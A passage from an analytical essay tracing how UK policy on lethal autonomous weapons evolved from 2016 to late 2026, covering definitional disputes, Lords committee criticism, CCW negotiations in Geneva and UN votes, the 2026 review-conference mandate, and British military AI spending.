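He made one new promise, that the UK would never try to develop lethal weapons that worked "without any human control". This commitment lasts longer than Hammond's "no plans", but it may exclude very little, because the government already counted setting a weapon's parameters as human control.

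## How UK policy developed from 2016 to 2026

In the ten years after the exchange of letters, the UK kept promising not to build fully autonomous weapons, but it changed its definition of them and then declined to define them. In Geneva, it initially doubted the value of new guidelines but later helped write some. By November 2026, it had still not supported a binding treaty.

### What the UK counts as autonomous

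In 2017 the Ministry of Defence replaced its 2011 definition of an autonomous system in JDP 0-30.2, a new doctrine publication on unmanned aircraft. The new definition dropped the idea that an autonomous system would be self-aware, but the standard remained high. The system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose a course of action on that basis without depending on human oversight. Machines that only follow rules still counted as "automated".

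Israel's Harpy shows why the wording matters. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its operators choose the area and load the radar signals it should look for. When Harpy detects a matching signal, it attacks the radar without needing a person's approval.

The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Harpy meets that definition, but under the UK's 2017 doctrine it is automated, because it compares signals with a stored list and does not understand what its commander wants to achieve. A British government could therefore have bought Harpy and still truthfully said that it had no fully autonomous weapons, as it defined them.

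In April 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, in which it called the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments and asked the ministry to bring it into line. The government replied that it had no plans to change the definition.

In a policy statement of June 2022, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the ministry said there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That description covers weapons that the 2017 definition left out, such as Harpy. The ministry added that the involvement could be live supervision or setting the weapon's parameters beforehand, as Alistair Burt had told the Commons in 2013. The policy would therefore allow Harpy if its operators set tight enough limits, but the ministry did not say how tight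 they had to be.

A second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, returned to the problem in December 2023. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, found that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon and urged it to adopt one. The government declined in February 2024, which is consistent with its warning in Geneva about drawing "arbitrary lines". Because the government will not say which weapons count as fully autonomous, nobody outside the ministry can check the promise not to build them.

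### A ban called "premature"

When the GGE met in Geneva in March 2019, the Guardian's *UK, US and Russia among those opposing killer robot ban* reported that the UK, Australia, Israel, Russia and the US spoke forcefully against legal regulation. A Ministry of Defence spokesperson told the paper that a pre-emptive ban was "premature" because states had not agreed on the characteristics of LAWS. The spokesperson repeated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them.

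Tobias Ellwood had given the same reason in 2016. Agreement on a definition could remove that objection, but it would not address another concern of British negotiators, reported by the Guardian, that a ban might stop the UK from exploiting the military advantages of AI in weapons. The negotiators said that no British offensive weapon would be able to attack without human control and input, but this promise does not cover defensive weapons such as a ship's guns.

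Critics of the British position said AI was letting existing weapons find their own targets over a wider area and for longer. Richard Moyes, managing director of the group Article 36, repeated its warning that this obscures who decides on an attack. The same week, the British military announced a £2.5 million project on drone swarms.

### The joint proposal of 2023

By 2023 the UK had joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the US in putting forward draft articles on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. In its statement to the GGE that year, the UK explained that states would work out together "what levels or uses of autonomy would and would not be acceptable", then set up expert groups, share good practice and agree on positive measures for developing and using the weapons.

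This was a real change from April 2015, when the delegation was "not convinced" that additional guidelines were worth having, but it did not extend to new law. The delegation told the GGE that "there is no gap" in how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, which it called a long-held position. A text of this kind could make it easier to show that a government had broken the law, and might be awkward for governments that read IHL loosely, but it would not make any lawful weapon unlawful.

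The delegation also rejected the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. It argued that states had banned those lasers, like chemical and biological weapons, because of their effect, whereas autonomy is neither a type of weapon nor a type of effect. It said a ban on the technology "as we understand it today" would soon be out of date, but IHL would not, because it governs how armed forces use weapons.

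This argument is strong against a ban on AI in weapons but weaker against a rule requiring meaningful human control, which would also govern how armed forces use weapons.

The delegation had moved away from Burt's "they will not" on whether machines could ever help armed forces comply with the law. It now said that autonomous systems might improve compliance by supplying better evidence and analysis and by making precautions more responsive. Software that advises a human could provide those benefits, so the statement does not go as far as William Boothby's argument for machines that outdo soldiers.

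Weapons reviews remained central to British policy. In a report to the UN, the government said it had committed in 2024 to adapting its review process to recent advances in weapons technology.

### Votes in New York, talks in Geneva

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, asking the Secretary-General to gather states' views. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and a single country cannot block them because the Assembly has no consensus rule. On 2 December 2024 the UK voted for the second, resolution 79/62, which led to consultations in New York the following May. The UN recorded 166 votes in favour, 3 against (Belarus, North Korea and Russia) and 15 abstentions. The US also voted yes, while China, India, Israel, Poland and Ukraine abstained. A yes vote evidently meant support for more discussion among all UN members, not necessarily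 for a treaty.

The UK did not want that discussion to displace the one in Geneva. At the New York consultations in May 2025, it helped lead a joint statement describing the CCW as the "best opportunity" for progress. The campaign group Article 36, in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, says the purpose was to stop states from taking up the issue anywhere else. That is a campaigner's interpretation of British motives, but keeping the issue in the CCW does give Russia a veto.

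The Geneva talks had meanwhile become more substantial. In 2023 CCW members told the GGE to draw up, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In diplomacy, an instrument can be a treaty or a document with no legal force, so governments could work on the content while they disagreed about its status. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, kept revising a "rolling text" of these elements. A 2026 version reported by ThePrint called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, wording very close to that of the UK's 2022 policy.

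On 5 September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The 42 included France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, but not the UK. The group Article 36 contrasted the UK's absence with a speech Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had given at the General Assembly a year before, warning that armed forces were deploying AI "without agreed rules".

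In a working paper for CCW members that November, the United Kingdom (2025) praised the rolling text as the group's best chance of fulfilling its mandate. It proposed to use the text for "further discussions and deliberations", whereas the 42 states had spoken of negotiations. Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament the same month, in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament, that the UK wanted to encourage agreement on "appropriate norms and standards", a phrase that can include measures that are not legally binding.

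### What the UK accepted in September 2026

On 4 September 2026, after thirty days of meetings over three years, the GGE adopted its report by consensus. In den Bosch summarised it for a preparatory committee the following week, and a machine-made transcript of the session is among the United Nations' records of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements include:

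- a characterisation of LAWS
- a statement that IHL applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations
- a requirement of human judgement and control, to ensure that their use complies with the law
- measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, on the footing that people can understand its likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The UK "warmly" welcomed the result.

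By joining this consensus, the UK gave up part of its earlier position. In 2019 it had called a ban premature because states could not agree on the characteristics of LAWS, and they had now agreed on a characterisation. In 2016 Ellwood had rejected meaningful human control as too subjective to be useful. "Judgement and control" is no more precise, though the report specifies how people should exercise it. The UK had not accepted that any of this should become a treaty, because the report leaves the nature of the instrument open.

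The British delegate told the committee that the UK wanted a new mandate that would build on the report and "command broad support". The statement did not mention negotiations or legal force, so it was compatible with either the Russian or the Austrian position. Russia, speaking just before the UK, wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Austria, speaking just after, asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said that another round of deliberation would solve nothing.

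Russia also told the committee that IHL applied fully to these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, and that the weapons could bring large benefits. The UK had made much the same argument in 2015, except that Russia also insisted that each state should decide what human control means.

### The review conference of November 2026

CCW members met in Geneva on 16 November for their seventh review conference, which had to decide what would follow the GGE's report. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable in his draft mandate, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028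 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, as consultations on his draft began, 163 countries voted at the UN in New York for another resolution on autonomous weapons.

Neither proposal was a ban. The seven states did not list any weapons to prohibit, and a binding protocol could have regulated most autonomous weapons and outlawed only a few. Backing such negotiations would still have committed the UK to seeking new law. Agreeing to negotiate an instrument whose legal status is undecided commits a government to less, because it can take part throughout and still argue for a political declaration at the end.

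The UK's position seems to have been near the weaker end of this range. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, the UK, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted being bound by a new law and advocated a non-binding agreement. This account is second-hand, and the inclusion of France and Germany is surprising because they had said a year earlier that they were ready to negotiate. But the statement they joined in 2025 referred to "an instrument" and did not require a treaty, so they could have wanted both negotiations and a non-binding result. The account of the UK's position is consistent with everything the government had put on record since 2023.

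The bargaining took place behind closed doors, but Magnus Løvold reconstructed it in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the drafts is detailed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the main terms of the proposal were all in square brackets, which mark disagreement between states. On Friday, "protocol" became "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text said states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had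 replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The 128 parties therefore have until 2028 to draw up an instrument, and any one of them can block the result. They have not decided whether it will be legally binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). That is close to what the UK and its partners proposed in 2023.

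Campaigners criticised the mandate. Stop Killer Robots, the renamed Campaign, called it "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch found it "disappointing". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, spoke of "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen as falling short.

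Accounts of the talks' failure mostly blamed Russia and the US. Løvold holds both responsible, while diplomats quoted by the Guardian said Russia filibustered and American delegates looked for a consensus. None of these accounts suggests that the UK brought the talks down, and British support for a treaty probably would not have moved Russia. The fairer criticism of the UK concerns its choice of forum. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Those countries could write one without Russia, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The UK joined both of those treaties. In its working paper of November 2025, it called them a crucial part of humanitarian disarmament and promised to go on urging others to join, but described the CCW as the best forum for autonomous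 weapons.

One argument for the British preference is that a treaty without Russia, the US, China or Israel would not bind the countries most likely to use the weapons. Doughty made a similar point when he said the CCW's conclusions would have the most meaningful impact because it is inclusive and works by consensus. After November 2026, the argument depends on whether the CCW can reach any conclusion with legal force.

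### British plans and the war in Ukraine

While diplomats negotiated over wording, the UK was investing heavily in autonomous systems. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the government's Defence Investment Plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to these systems by 2030. On 24 August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that made the UK the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. On 22 September he announced a partnership with the US on AI and autonomy, intended partly to help the two countries' forces work together.

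None of this proves that the UK is building weapons that choose their own targets, because "autonomous systems" can include unarmed drones and mine-clearing boats, and battlefield data can train software that only advises an operator. But the government has no published definition to compare the spending with. Cole and Wilkinson want the government to make testing mandatory and to be open about how it puts military AI into use.

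In October 2026, the Conservative MP Stuart Anderson asked the Foreign Office how the UK was working with others to regulate military AI. In her answer, published as UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), the minister, Uma Kumaran, cited a UN resolution on AI in the military domain, a series of international conferences on responsible use, and work within NATO. She spoke of "practical risk-reduction measures" but did not mention any treaty or the review conference, which was less than four weeks away.

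In April 2015 the British delegation told the Geneva meeting that LAWS "do not exist and may never exist". In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians. Cole and Wilkinson describe this as reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of civilian deaths caused by a weapon with no human involvement.

That forecast was wrong on the plain definition. It may still hold on the UK's old definitions, because the drone could find and kill three people without understanding its commander's intentions. Whether Russia's forces broke the law depends on what they sent the drone to attack and what they knew about its reliability, so a defender of the British position can say that existing rules already cover the case. Human Rights Watch had questioned in 2015 whether a court could convict anyone under those rules.
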